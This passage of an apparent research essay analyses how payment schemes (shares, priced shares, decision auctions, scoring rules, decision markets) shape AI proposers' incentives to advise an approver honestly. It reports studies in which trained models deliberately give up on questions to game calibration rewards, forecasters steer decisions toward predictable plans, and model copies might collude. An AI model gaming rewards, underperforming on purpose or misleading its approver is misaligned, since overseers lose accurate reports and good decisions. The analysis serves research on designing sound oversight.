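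If a single expert receives a share $\alpha$ of the gain and the information is free, the principal gives away $\alpha$ of its value unnecessarily. If the information costs slightly more than $\alpha$ of its value, the expert doesn't look for it, and the principal loses almost $1-\alpha$ of its value. A share of one half balances these two losses. With $n$ experts, the same reasoning gives each a share of $1/(n+1)$. The worst-case regret, which is the most the principal can fall short of the ideal, is then $n/(n+1)$ of the value of the information, or two thirds with two experts and ten elevenths with ten. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no other payment scheme has a better worst case, including schemes that also pay for predictions. This guarantee assumes that the experts settle on the equilibrium that is best for the principal.

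The principal can do better if it knows more about the experts. In one of their cases, it knows that all the experts can obtain the same information at the same cost, and that missing one necessary piece makes the rest worthless. The best shares are then unequal, even though the experts are identical. With two experts, the shares are 40% and 20%, and the worst-case regret falls from 67% to 60%. The shares differ because expensive research is worth doing only if one expert is enough, so only one expert needs a large share.

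Developers of AI systems can avoid much of this tradeoff. If rewards cost the approver nothing, they can credit every proposer with the full value of the result and deduct only the cost of its own search. The best division of the research is then an equilibrium, because each proposer weighs the whole benefit against its own cost. Proposers could still get stuck in an equilibrium where each waits for the others.

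A share is also an expensive way to reward careful evaluation, because most of it pays for results that are weak evidence of the adviser's judgment. Keppo and Li (2025), in *Three Tiers and Thresholds*, model an analyst who studies an investment and recommends investing or passing. In their numerical example, a safe alternative returns 1. With the best linear share, the analyst is right 75% of the time and the firm keeps 1.008. If the firm instead pays a bonus only when the analyst recommends investing and the return is high, or recommends passing and the return is low, the analyst is always right and the firm keeps 1.1. Keppo and Li also prove that the best contract never leaves the firm with more than twice what a linear share would.

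Their analyst is paid for correctly rejecting an investment, because otherwise it would have a reason to sound more optimistic than it is. This bonus pays out when the firm has avoided a bad investment, which makes it different from short-selling. But the firm has to learn how the rejected investment performed, as it might if a competitor made it. It will seldom be possible to learn how a rejected AI plan would have performed.

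### Charging for the share

The other repair still pays unsuccessful proposers nothing, but it charges the successful one. Under a priced share, the winner receives 10% of the realized value and pays a fixed price. The obvious price is 7, the amount the same share would be worth under the status quo. A's proposer then expects 6 − 7 = −1 if the approver picks its plan, so it does better by not proposing it. B's proposer expects 8 − 7 = 1 if its plan is picked, the same amount it gained by displacing the status quo under the common share.

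This removes the incentive to push plans that are worse than the status quo, but not the incentive to push the second-best plan. Suppose a third proposer has a plan C with a 0.75 chance of success. Its share is worth 7.5, so it gains 0.5 if the approver picks plan C and nothing if the approver picks plan B. It therefore still has an incentive to mislead the approver, though a much smaller one than the 7.5 it would gain under a winner-only share.

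The approver also has to know what the status quo is worth. If it underestimates the status quo's chance of success at 0.6 and charges 6, a proposer whose plan has a 0.65 chance expects to gain 0.5 by displacing a better status quo. If it overestimates the chance at 0.78 and charges 7.8, plan C's proposer won't propose it, even when there is no plan B and plan C would improve on the status quo.

A price between 7.5 and 8 would remove C's temptation and still leave B's proposer a gain. The approver doesn't know these figures, but the proposers do.

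### Letting proposers bid

In a decision auction, the price comes from the proposers' bids. Each proposer bids for the right to have its plan adopted and receive the 10% share. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The approver enters a bid of 7 for the status quo, which stays in place if nobody bids more.

Let $h$ be the highest bid that a proposer faces, including the approver's. If the proposer wins with plan $x$, it expects

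$$cV(x) - h,$$

and if it loses, it gets nothing. Its own bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. The proposer therefore wants to win when $cV(x)$ is greater than $h$ and to lose when it is smaller, and it achieves this by bidding $cV(x)$. In the example, A's proposer bids 6, C's bids 7.5 and B's bids 8. B's proposer wins, pays 7.5 and expects to gain 0.5. C's proposer could win only by bidding more than 8, and would then expect 7.5 − 8 = −0.5.

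The winner's expected gain of 0.5 is 10% of the 5 by which plan B beats the next-best option. Proposers with nothing useful to offer earn nothing, and adding more of them doesn't raise the total pay. The auction therefore avoids the main costs of the common share. The approver also no longer has to judge the proposers' arguments, because the bids determine which plan wins.

All this depends on five assumptions. The approver must commit to accepting the highest bid, since otherwise proposers could bid high just to impress it. Proposers must not collude. If C's proposer agrees to stay out, B's proposer pays 7 instead of 7.5, and copies of the same model might easily reach such an agreement. Proposers must also care only about their own pay. A losing bidder pays nothing, so C's proposer could bid 7.9 just to reduce its rival's expected gain to 0.1, and it would have reason to if developers kept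 whichever model had earned more. Proposers must be able to cover losses, because B's proposer has an 80% chance of gaining 2.5 and a 20% chance of losing 7.5. Finally, each proposer must know at least as much about its own plan as its rivals do, which is perhaps the least realistic assumption.

### When proposers know about each other's plans

Suppose two proposers offer nearly the same plan and each has separate evidence about its chance of success. Each proposer's evidence is equally likely to suggest 0.6 or 0.8, and the true chance is the average of the two figures. A proposer whose evidence suggests 0.6 expects its rival's figure to be 0.7 on average, so it estimates the true chance at 0.65 and bids 6.5 for a share that pays 10 if the plan succeeds. A rival with a figure of 0.8 would outbid it, so it can win only if the rival's figure is also 0.6. The true chance is then 0.6, and the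 winner has paid 6.5 for a share worth 6. This is the winner's curse. Winning is evidence against the plan because it shows that no other bidder rated the plan more highly.

A bidder who understands this will bid 6 while still expecting the share to be worth 6.5, so an approver can't read the bid as a forecast. Information about a rival's plan is even harder to use. If C's proposer learns that plan B has a hidden flaw, it can't express this by bidding on its own plan. It could warn B's proposer, which might then lower its bid, but C's proposer would gain just as much from inventing a flaw that B's proposer believed. Under a common share, a true warning that plan B had only a 0.5 chance would raise the pay of C's proposer from 5 to 7.5, while a false one would lower it from 8 to 7.5. The auction therefore seems better suited to proposers that each know only their own plan, and the common share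 to proposers that can usefully check one another's plans.

The same inference from winning can make advisers exaggerate. Ambrus, Baranovskyi and Kolb, in *A delegation-based theory of expertise*, study two experts who each receive a noisy signal about the best action and then propose one. The principal must choose one of these binding proposals. Both experts care about the result no matter who carries out the work, like holders of a common share, but each also has a bias. For example, both might want a somewhat larger budget than the principal does.

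The principal knows about the biases and picks the smaller proposal. An expert whose proposal wins can therefore infer that the other expert's signal was probably higher and its own probably too low. Each expert allows for this in advance by adding more than its bias to its signal. If both have bias $b$ and the noise in each signal has standard deviation $\sigma$, each adds $b + \sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$. On average, picking the smaller proposal cancels the extra $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, so the final action is still too large by $b$. But its variance is about 32% lower than with one expert, so a second expert with the same bias is still useful.

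Ambrus and colleagues then add a bonus $B$ for the expert whose proposal wins, much like the flat reward for approval. The experts now compete by making smaller proposals, and the average error of the final action becomes

$$b - \frac{B}{2\sqrt{\pi}\,\sigma}.$$

With $b = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 2$, a bonus of about 3.5 removes the average error. A larger bonus makes the action too small. A principal that has to pay the bonus itself should offer one only when the bias is more than about 1.8 times the noise.

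A reward for being selected can thus improve the outcome when advisers are already biased. This depends on the principal knowing the direction of the bias and being able to compare the proposals on a single scale. It also depends on the advisers being unable to make false claims about what their proposals would achieve. This result doesn't help an approver decide whether to believe a forecast of 0.9 for plan A.

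In another version of the model, the unsuccessful expert gets the same payoff whatever action is taken. The experts then exaggerate more. Only the winner loses when the action differs from what it wanted, so winning is worth less and competition is weaker. Ambrus and colleagues note that the experts would instead exaggerate less in this version if the winner gained from a good action rather than losing from a bad one. A winner-only share is closer to that case, since the proposer whose plan is chosen receives part of a gain.

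### Shares that cannot fall below zero

The priced share and the auction both work by making a proposer lose if its plan fails. If the developers charge 7 but never let the total payment fall below zero, a proposer receives 3 if its plan succeeds and nothing if it fails. A's proposer then expects 1.8 instead of −1 and wants to take part. With the same floor in the auction, a proposer paying any price below 10 could gain and could not lose. All the proposers would be willing to bid up to 10, so the bids would not show which plan was best.

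A floor at zero makes gambles attractive under the common share, as it does under the winner-only share. A plan with an even chance of gaining 180 or losing 80 is worth only 50 on average, but every proposer would recommend it because they would expect to be paid 9 from it and 8 from plan B.

The fees of hedge fund managers have the same problem. Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, imagine a manager named Oz who has no investment skill and raises \$100 million. He sells about 111 options for \$100,000 each and puts all the money in Treasury bills yielding 4%. Each option pays the buyer \$1 million if a particular event, which has a 10% chance, happens during the year. In nine years out of ten, the event doesn't happen and the fund is up 15.5%. If it does happen, the investors lose almost everything. Before fees, they can expect no more than they would get from Treasury bills.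 But Oz charges the usual 2% of the fund plus 20% of returns above the benchmark, so he can expect to make more than \$19 million in five years. He also has a 59% chance of getting through those years without a crash, and so without being found out.

Foster and Young prove that an unskilled manager can earn fees by imitating a skilled one under any fee contract without penalties. If the skilled manager reliably beats the benchmark by 3% a year for ten years, the imitator can match that record with probability $1/1.03^{10}$, or 74%, and so expects at least 74% of the skilled manager's fees. Requiring managers to invest their own money in the fund doesn't change this ratio. Penalties don't separate the two either, because managers have to set money aside to cover them. A skilled manager could have earned high returns on that money, so any penalty large enough to deter an unskilled, risk-neutral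 manager also deters the skilled one.

The published version, *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010), adds that postponing bonuses or clawing them back does not stop managers from gaming their fees unless they also disclose their positions and strategies. The equivalent for proposers would be for the approver to examine how a plan could fail, as well as how often the proposer's plans have succeeded.

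Lagziel and Lehrer (2018), in *Transferable Deposits as a Screening Mechanism*, found a way around the result by having managers put their deposits into a common pool, which the investor divides according to relative performance. This can keep out the weaker managers as long as nobody can more than double the money in one period. However, the investor has to see how every manager performed, while the approver sees the result of only one plan. A condition studied in Kou (2015), *Separating Skilled and Unskilled Fund Managers by Contract Design*, seems easier to apply. It lets investors withdraw as soon as returns turn bad, much as an approver could stop a plan that misses an early milestone.

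### Do negative training rewards solve this?

Much of Foster and Young's argument does not apply to a model in training. Training rewards can be negative, and the model cannot go bankrupt, has no better use for a deposit and cannot refuse to take part. The developers can therefore penalize proposers for failure without driving away the good ones.

Developers can avoid negative payments by adding 7 to every payment under the priced share. The proposer with the winning plan then receives the plain 10% share, and each of the others receives a fixed 7. A's proposer would receive 6 if its plan won and 7 if it lost, so it still prefers to lose. If the proposers were human experts, a guaranteed 7 would attract anyone able to submit a plan, but developers decide which models take part.

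Negative rewards help only if failures occur while developers are still computing rewards. A plan with a 1% chance of disaster each time it is used has a 37% chance of causing no disaster in 100 training decisions. In that case, training reinforces the plan as if it were safe, however large the penalty would have been. The same happens if the damage appears only after training ends. Developers who cap extreme rewards to keep training stable also put a limit back on how much a proposer can lose.

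The limit also returns when developers use results to decide which models to keep, because the worst they can do to a model is stop using it. Suppose they test eleven models on one decision each and keep the one with the best result. One model's plan yields 75 for certain, while each of the other ten has an even chance of yielding 100 or nothing. The developers will keep one of the ten more than 99.9% of the time, although those ten models' plans are worth only 50 each on average. Testing each model on many decisions would quickly show that the ten are worse, but a model whose plans fail as rarely as Oz's fund could still look like the best one for years.

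## Accuracy scores when only the chosen plan can be scored

A share payment gives a proposer a stake in how the project turns out, and developers need prices, bids or penalties to keep that stake in line with the approver's. An accuracy score pays as much for correctly predicting failure as for correctly predicting success, so it seems to give the proposer no stake in the outcome and no reason to promote a plan. Developers also don't have to say what success is worth. Hudson considers this important because specifying what people want is a famously difficult part of AI alignment. He connects it with "Oracle AI", a proposal to restrict very capable systems to making predictions instead of letting them pursue goals.

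A rejected plan can't be scored, so a proposer that doesn't care whether its plan succeeds can still care whether the approver picks it.

### When each proposer forecasts its own plan

Suppose each proposer forecasts only its own plan. The approver takes the plan with the highest forecast, or keeps the status quo if no forecast is above 0.7. The winner receives $1-(o-q)^2$ and the others receive nothing.

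With honest forecasts, plan B wins and A's proposer gets 0. If A's proposer claims 0.81 instead of 0.6, plan A wins and its proposer expects a score of 0.76 − 0.21² ≈ 0.716. The false forecast lowers its expected score by 0.044 from what an honest forecast would earn if plan A were chosen, but an honest forecast would not get plan A chosen. This scheme therefore gives A's proposer an incentive to mislead, and the approver loses 20 as a result.

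B's proposer can respond by forecasting 0.82, and both have reason to keep going higher. Even a forecast of 1 earns A's proposer 0.6 on average, which is much better than losing. But at a forecast of 1, the formula pays 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the accuracy score becomes a winner-only share. When both proposers forecast 1, the approver sees two identical forecasts.

Developers can't fix this by making the score larger, because multiplying it by ten multiplies both the penalty for exaggerating and the reward for being chosen by ten. A skeptical approver can't easily fix it either. For A's proposer to prefer an honest 0.6 to a false 0.8, the approver would have to accept forecasts of 0.6 about 95% as often as forecasts of 0.8, which would make the forecasts of very little use to the approver.

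### The effect of the score's zero point

*FutureWorld*'s version of the score, $-(o-q)^2$, is always lower by 1. That doesn't matter to a forecaster who always receives a score, but here it reverses the incentive. A's proposer now expects −0.24 if the approver picks its plan and B's proposer expects −0.16, while a rejected proposer still gets 0, so both would rather be rejected. B's proposer can get its plan rejected by forecasting 0.69, and the approver will then keep the status quo and miss out on 10. The proposer isn't penalized for this false forecast, because nobody scores the forecast for a rejected plan.

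A constant somewhere between 0 and 1 might seem to balance the two. If the score is $k-(o-q)^2$, an honest proposer whose plan has probability $p$ of success has a selection gain of

$$k - p(1-p).$$

The second term is 0.24 for plan A and 0.16 for plan B. This term ranges from 0 for a certain outcome to 0.25 for a coin toss, so a given $k$ can make the selection gain zero for at most two probabilities, $p$ and $1-p$. Paying rejected proposers a fixed amount doesn't help because it is equivalent to changing $k$.

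No other strictly proper scoring rule avoids this. For a fixed forecast, the expected score is a straight line in the true probability. Suppose honest forecasters expected the same score $c$ whatever the true probability was. The line for a forecast of 0.6 would have to equal $c$ at 0.6 and lie below $c$ everywhere else, since a forecaster with any other belief must expect a lower score from reporting 0.6 than from reporting honestly. No straight line can do this, because one that lies below $c$ on one side of 0.6 lies above it on the other.

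Developers could instead pay a rejected proposer the expected score implied by its own forecast $q$, which is $1-q(1-q)$. A's proposer would then expect 0.76 from an honest forecast, whether or not its plan was chosen. But it could get 1 by forecasting 0 and being rejected.

A well-chosen constant can still do something useful, because it works like the price in a priced share. Suppose the approver knows that the status quo has a 0.7 chance of success and sets $k = 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$. To win, a proposer has to forecast more than 0.7. A forecast right at that threshold earns, on average,

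$$0.21 - 0.09p - 0.49(1-p) = 0.4(p - 0.7),$$

which is negative for every plan worse than the status quo, and a higher forecast would only make it worse. A's proposer therefore stays out, while B's proposer expects 0.05 from an honest forecast. As with the priced share, the second-best plan is still a problem. The proposer of plan C, with its 0.75 chance, expects about 0.019 from claiming 0.81 and displacing plan B.

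This also works only when the status quo is more likely to succeed than to fail. If its chance of success is 0.3, the same method gives $k = 0.21$, but a forecast at the threshold earns $0.4(0.3 - p)$, so proposers gain from plans that are worse than the status quo. A proposer whose honest forecast is between 0.3 and 0.7 would rather not have its plan chosen.

### When one forecaster covers every plan

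The approver could avoid the competition to be scored by asking one forecaster for a conditional forecast of every option, including the status quo. The forecaster then gets a score whichever option the approver picks, so the score's zero point no longer matters.

Asking for conditional forecasts is sensible because a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) give the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads policymakers to impose social distancing, which prevents the rise. There may be no correct single forecast in such a case, but there can be a correct pair, one with distancing and one without. However, they prove that ordinary proper scoring rules generally still fail to elicit correct forecasts when the forecasts influence what people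 do.

This failure doesn't appear in the running example. An honest forecaster expects a score of 0.76 if the approver picks plan A, 0.79 under the status quo and 0.84 if it picks plan B. The approver ranks the three options in the same order, so the forecaster has no incentive to mislead.

Othman and Sandholm, who first formalized the problem in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), give an example where the two orders differ. One plan succeeds with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.25. The forecaster receives 1 plus the base-10 logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If it is honest, the approver picks the better plan and the forecaster expects

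$$1 + \log_{10} 0.5 \approx 0.70.$$

Now suppose it reports 0.2 for the better plan and an honest 0.25 for the worse one. The approver picks the worse plan, and the forecaster expects

$$1 + 0.25\log_{10} 0.25 + 0.75\log_{10} 0.75 \approx 0.756.$$

The approver's chance of success has halved, while the forecaster's expected score has risen slightly. The score rises because the worse plan usually fails, which makes its outcome easier to predict than that of the better plan, which has a 50% chance of success. Hudson points out that every strictly proper scoring rule gives a higher average score when the true distribution is more extreme, so a forecaster that can influence the decision has a reason to steer it toward predictable plans.

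With the quadratic score and two possible outcomes, the forecaster prefers whichever plan has a chance of success further from one half. It ranks two plans differently from the approver exactly when their chances add up to less than 1. In the running example, the chances of every pair of options add up to at least 1. But if a plan with a 0.1 chance of success were added, the forecaster would expect a score of 0.91 from it and only 0.84 from plan B. The forecaster could gain 0.07 by claiming that every other option had an even lower chance, and the approver would lose 70.

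An approver that already knew the status quo's 0.7 chance would not be misled this way, because the forecaster would have to claim more than 0.7 for the bad plan and would lose more from the inaccuracy than it gained. This protection fails when the chances of success are low. If the known chance is 0.3, the forecaster gains about 0.08 by claiming just over 0.3 for a plan whose real chance is 0.1.

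Disagreement is also more common when plans differ in how much they could achieve. Suppose one plan has an even chance of yielding 200 and another yields 60 for certain. The approver should take the first, which is worth 100 on average. But the forecaster expects an accuracy score of 0.75 if the first is chosen and 1 if the second is, and it can get the second chosen by reporting that the first plan's chance is below 0.3. So an accuracy score can create a bias against ambitious plans even when no proposed plan is likely to fail.

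This kind of manipulation would be hard to detect. In Othman and Sandholm's example, the forecaster lies only about the plan that the approver rejects. It honestly gives the chosen plan a 0.25 chance of success. After a hundred such decisions, about a quarter of the chosen plans will have succeeded, so the forecaster's record will look well calibrated.

### Othman and Sandholm's impossibility results

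Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule is strictly proper when the forecasts fully determine the approver's decision, because the forecaster can't have a strict incentive to be honest about a plan that won't be carried out. Suppose the approver picks plan B whether the forecaster reports 0.6 or 0.5 for plan A. A strictly proper rule has to pay more on average for reporting 0.6 if A's true chance is 0.6, and more for reporting 0.5 if it is 0.5. But the approver carries out plan B either way, so A's true chance has no effect on the expected payment for either report, and no rule can meet both requirements.

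Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, extend this to every decision rule that ever gives an option no chance of being chosen. Approvers can avoid the problem if they are willing to choose at random and give every option some chance.

This result is fairly harmless by itself. The forecaster has no strict reason to tell the truth about rejected plans, but that doesn't give it a reason to lie. Boeken and colleagues distinguish forecasts that are correct for options the approver might take from forecasts that are also correct for the others, and the first kind would be acceptable to most approvers. A weaker requirement, called quasi-strict properness, is met when the approver ends up with the best plan, the forecaster is honest about that plan, and the forecaster gains nothing by lying about the rest.

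If the approver takes the plan with the highest forecast, no symmetric scoring rule can ensure that the forecaster does best by getting the best plan chosen. A rule is symmetric if swapping the labels "success" and "failure" doesn't change the payments, as with the quadratic and logarithmic scores. An honest forecaster then expects the same score from a plan with a 0.2 chance of success as from one with a 0.8 chance. The expected score is lowest at one half and rises toward both ends, so the forecaster expects a higher score from a plan with a 0.25 chance than from one with a 0.5 chance. It can get the worse plan chosen by understating the better one's chance, without penalty, because only the chosen plan is scored. Othman and Sandholm did find a rule that works by treating success and failure differently, but it requires someone to say which outcome is better, which a symmetric rule does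 not.

### Do trained models learn to prefer predictable failure?

Some experiments come close to testing this by having a language model answer a question and state its confidence that the answer is correct. The answer corresponds to the plan and the confidence to the forecast, but the model picks the answer itself and doesn't have to persuade anyone.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) started with a model that answered 63.0% of questions correctly on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several texts. When they trained it on the Brier score alone, accuracy fell to zero, because the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which earns a perfect score. When they applied the same reward only to the part of the output after the answer, where the model gives its forecast, accuracy stayed at 62.0%. So the collapse came from letting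 the score shape the choice of answer.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the same collapse in a smaller model on four sets of questions, under both the Brier and the logarithmic score. On easy questions from one mathematics set, a model rewarded only for correct answers got 95% right, while models rewarded only for calibration got less than 0.1% right.

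They also tried a reward of 1 for a correct answer combined with a double-weighted Brier score. With this reward, the model can expect a higher score by failing on purpose whenever its chance of answering correctly is below one half. On a version of HotpotQA with some of the source texts removed, the model trained this way answered 53% of easy questions correctly, compared with 63% for the model rewarded only for correctness, and under 10% of hard questions, compared with 21%. It apparently gave up mostly on questions it was unlikely to get right, as this reward encourages.

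But models don't always learn to exploit such an incentive. The same double-weighted reward barely changed accuracy on one mathematics set and reduced it to zero on another. Damani and colleagues combined a correctness reward with the logarithmic score, which also makes deliberate failure worthwhile when success is unlikely. The model gave up on nearly every item in a toy prediction task, but on HotpotQA it still answered 59.5% of questions correctly and showed no sign of giving up.

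Hudson ran a small simulation with a separate decision-maker, which is closer to the proposer's situation. A neural network forecast the results of eight possible actions, and the decision-maker was more likely to take actions with more favorable forecasts. When he trained the network on plain accuracy, its forecasts became more accurate for the actions taken but less accurate across all actions, because it was influencing the choice. The decision-maker's results stopped improving early, at a lower level than with a zero-sum score. The problem also reinforced itself, because the less accurate the forecast for an action was, the more the network's score improved when it kept that action from being chosen. Hudson built the forecasts' influence on the decision directly into the training, so the simulation shows what a model does once it optimizes for that influence, but not that ordinary training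 would lead a model to do so.

### Traders in a decision market

An approver could also collect forecasts from many people through a decision market, an idea from the economist Robin Hanson. Each option has its own prediction market. The approver takes the option whose market has the highest price, and trades in the other markets are void.

In the version that Chen and colleagues analyze, each trader earns the score of its own forecast minus the score of the forecast before it. With the quadratic score, a trader who moves a price from $q_0$ to the true probability $p$ expects

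$$(p - q_0)^2.$$

The term $p(1-p)$ has dropped out, so traders no longer prefer predictable plans. They prefer whichever option has the most inaccurate price, because they can earn the most by correcting it.

Chen and colleagues give the example of a manager who wants to hire the developer more likely to finish a project on time. Market prices put the chance at 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B. A trader agrees about B but believes A's chance is 70%. If the trader is honest, the manager hires B, and the trader earns nothing because B's price was already right. The trader can instead push B's price below 70%, so that the manager hires A, and profit from raising A's price to 70%. The trader loses nothing on the false trade in B's market because that market is void when B isn't hired.

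A trader can also manipulate the decision by exaggerating. If A's price were 50%, the trader could leave B's market alone and push A's price to 81%, overshooting the truth by 11 points. With the quadratic score, that still earns 0.2² − 0.11² ≈ 0.028 on average. Othman and Sandholm proved that when the decision-maker takes the option with the highest price, no scoring rule can in general prevent traders from gaining by exaggerating a worse option's chances.

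### How often do people exploit this?

Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017), in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, tested this with people recruited online. Each of two urns held 100 balls, either 32 or 68 of them black. A computer played the principal, whose goal was to draw a black ball, and used a market for each urn to decide which one to draw from. Traders knew exactly how many black balls each urn held and traded against an automated market maker for eight rounds.

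The researchers made manipulation as easy as they reasonably could. They excluded nearly half of the applicants for failing a test on the rules, and the trading screen showed the expected payout in each market. On average, manipulating the markets paid about five times as much as trading honestly.

In the first experiment, 398 people traded alone under one of four decision rules. Depending on the rule, the principal drew from both urns, picked one at random, always picked the higher-priced one, or picked the higher-priced one more often than the other. Only the last two rules give traders a reason to manipulate. The researchers counted how often the urn with fewer black balls had the higher final price.

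| How the principal chose | Worse urn had the higher price |
|---|---|
| Drew from both urns | 17.4% |
| At random | 18.9% |
| Usually the higher price | 21.5% |
| Always the higher price | 21.8% |

The difference is about 3 to 4 percentage points. Manipulation was profitable in half the rounds, so if everyone had exploited every opportunity, the worse urn would have won about half the time or more. People therefore used only a small fraction of their opportunities. But they did respond to the incentive. Price errors, summed over the two markets, were nearly 6 points larger under the last two rules when manipulation was profitable, and no larger when it wasn't.

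In the second experiment, 186 people traded in pairs, so one trader could profit by correcting the other's false price. Teschner and colleagues found no significant manipulation and concluded that a second trader eliminates manipulation. That conclusion seems too strong, because the estimated effect on price errors was −0.6 points with a standard error of 5.0, so the data are also compatible with an effect as large as the one among lone traders.

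Trained models may well manipulate more than the participants did. The participants had eight rounds to learn, for payments of about \$2.50. Teschner and colleagues say that even they felt tempted not to manipulate when they tried the one-player version, because they were so used to pushing a price toward what they believed. They also say that larger stakes or more practice might change the result. A model can practice for thousands of rounds, and training adjusts it toward whatever earned the higher score.

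### How these incentives compare with a winner-only share

To compare the schemes, suppose the developers multiply the quadratic score by 10, so that a perfect forecast pays as much as a successful project does under the 10% share. The table gives the expected gain from getting a worse option chosen. For the score on a proposer's own plan, suppose the proposer forecasts one percentage point above the better option's true chance. In the last column, suppose the approver relies on one forecaster for every option.

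| Worse option chosen over better one | Approver's loss | Winner-only share | Score on own plan only | One forecaster for all options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 over 0.8 | 20 | 6 | 7.2 | −0.8 |
| 0.6 over 0.7 | 10 | 6 | 7.5 | −0.3 |
| 0.25 over 0.5 | 25 | 2.5 | 7.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 over 0.8 | 70 | 1 | 4.1 | 0.7 |

Scoring proposers only on their own plans, and only if those plans are chosen, gives them more reason to mislead than paying them a share of the outcome does. This is true for any exaggerated forecast below 1, and at 1 the two schemes pay the same. The difference is largest for bad plans, because a share pays little for a plan that will probably fail, while the accuracy score still pays something for a forecast that was only partly wrong.

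A single forecaster has a much weaker incentive, and in the first two rows it has none. Its expected score from an honest forecast is always between 7.5 and 10, so it can never gain more than 2.5 by changing which option the approver picks. A winner-only share can pay almost 10 for a plan that displaces a slightly better one. But the forecaster's gain is unrelated to the approver's loss, which is 70 in the last row. A small gain may also be enough to shape a model's behavior when lying about the rejected plan carries no penalty. In the experiment where accuracy fell to zero, a perfectly calibrated model could have gained at most 0.25 per question on the original scale by giving up.

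## Combining a share and an accuracy score in one payment

A common share gives an adviser a reason to recommend the best plan but no reason to forecast its result accurately. An accuracy score rewards accurate forecasts but can make the adviser prefer a worse plan. A single payment can encourage both the best recommendation and an accurate forecast, most easily when one adviser covers every option and the only outcomes are success and failure.

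### Selling shares at rising prices

Othman and Sandholm's rule, which treats success and failure differently, pays $1-(1-q)^2$ if the chosen plan succeeds and $-q^2$ if it fails, where $q$ is the forecast for that plan. With $o = 1$ for success and $o = 0$ for failure, both cases fit one formula:

$$2qo - q^2.$$

The adviser in effect buys $2q$ shares, each paying 1 on success, for a total price of $q^2$. If the plan's true chance of success is $p$, the adviser expects

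$$2qp - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The last term is the quadratic score's penalty for a wrong forecast. The term $p^2$ rises with the chance of success, so the adviser wants the approver to pick the plan most likely to succeed. In Othman and Sandholm's example, where the two plans have chances of success of 0.5 and 0.25, an honest adviser now earns 0.25 from the better plan and 0.0625 from the worse one.

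| Option | Shares bought | Price paid | Expected proceeds | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A (0.6) | 1.2 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Status quo (0.7) | 1.4 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| Plan B (0.8) | 1.6 | 0.64 | 1.28 | 0.64 |

The price of each further share is half the number the adviser has already bought, so an adviser that recommends plan B keeps buying until it has 1.6 shares and the price reaches 0.8. If it stopped earlier, it would miss shares worth more than their price, and if it bought more, it would overpay. The approver can therefore work out the forecast from the number of shares bought.

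The rule is also a plain sum of the two schemes. Because $o^2 = o$,

$$2qo - q^2 = o + \left[1-(o-q)^2\right] - 1,$$

which is a share paying 1 on success, plus the quadratic score, minus a constant. The proportions matter. If the score counts $w$ times as much, an honest adviser expects $p - wp(1-p)$, apart from a constant. When $w$ is greater than 1, this falls at first as $p$ rises from zero, so the adviser prefers a hopeless plan to one with a small chance. Tan and colleagues' double-weighted reward has this flaw. When $w$ is 1 or less, the adviser always prefers the better plan.

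### Why the approver can pay for only one number

With only two possible outcomes, a plan's expected value determines the whole forecast, but most real plans have more than two. Oesterheld and Conitzer study the general case, in which an adviser recommends an action and forecasts its outcome, and the approver always follows the recommendation. They call the payment formula a decision scoring rule. The rule is proper if the adviser can do no better than to recommend the best action and forecast honestly.

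They show with an example why an accuracy score alone is not proper. Suppose the best plan is equally likely to yield 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100, so it is worth 55 on average, and another plan yields 10 for certain. In their version of the Brier score, an honest forecast earns 0.1 on average for the first plan and 1 for the second. The adviser therefore recommends the second plan, and the approver gets 45 less on average.

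Adding a share helps here, but not in every case. Suppose the adviser receives one hundredth of the realized value plus $w$ times the score. It then prefers the first plan as long as $w$ is below 0.5. But if the alternative yields a certain 50 instead of 10, $w$ has to be below about 0.056. Plans can always be closer in value than that, so no fixed positive $w$ works in every case. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a proper rule can strictly reward nothing beyond the best recommendation and an honest report of its expected value.

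In outline, the argument is that an honest adviser must expect the same payment from any two plans with the same expected value. If a coin toss between 0 and 100 paid the adviser less than a certain 50, it would still pay less after a tiny improvement that made it the better plan. For a fixed report, the expected payment is linear in the true probabilities, and no distribution with the reported expected value gives a higher expected payment than the reported distribution itself. If the report gives every outcome some chance, a linear function can reach its maximum there only if it is constant across all distributions with that expected value. The adviser therefore expects the same payment from the report whichever of these distributions is true, and loses nothing by describing one gamble as another with the same expected value.

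So this kind of payment can't strictly reward an adviser for revealing a plan's variance or its chance of disaster. An approver who worries about a disaster has to count the resulting loss in the value that the shares are based on. Approvers can safely use an accuracy score for facts that the decision doesn't affect. For example, an approver who is about to read an audit can pay the adviser for predicting what it will show.

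The payment must also be linear in the realized value $y$. If the adviser reports an expected value of $m$, every proper rule has the form

$$f(m)(y-m) + \int_0^m f(z)\,dz + C,$$

where $f(m)$ is the number of shares, which is never negative and never falls as $m$ rises, and $C$ is a constant. (A negative number of shares would let the adviser profit from failure.) Othman and Sandholm's rule is the case $f(m) = 2m$.

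The approver still has some choice of $f$. A constant $f$ gives an ordinary share. A share offered at one fixed price, like the priced share, makes $f$ jump at that price, so the adviser reveals only whether the plan is worth more than the price. If $f$ rises gradually, the adviser reveals the value itself. The adviser loses the most from errors where $f$ rises steeply, so an approver that mainly wants to know whether a plan beats the status quo could sell most of its shares at prices near 0.7. The price schedule has to be the same for every plan, because cheaper shares in plan A would give the adviser a reason to recommend plan A.

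### Two ways to reward the full forecast

Boeken and colleagues found that an approver can get the full forecast for the chosen plan if it knows that no two options are nearly tied. The approver pays the realized value plus a proper score whose whole range is smaller than the smallest difference in expected value between any two options. The proposer then can't raise its expected payment by choosing a worse plan that is easier to predict. They suggest that such a gap between options might exist when the choice is whether to take a high-risk, high-reward step, such as a risky operation.

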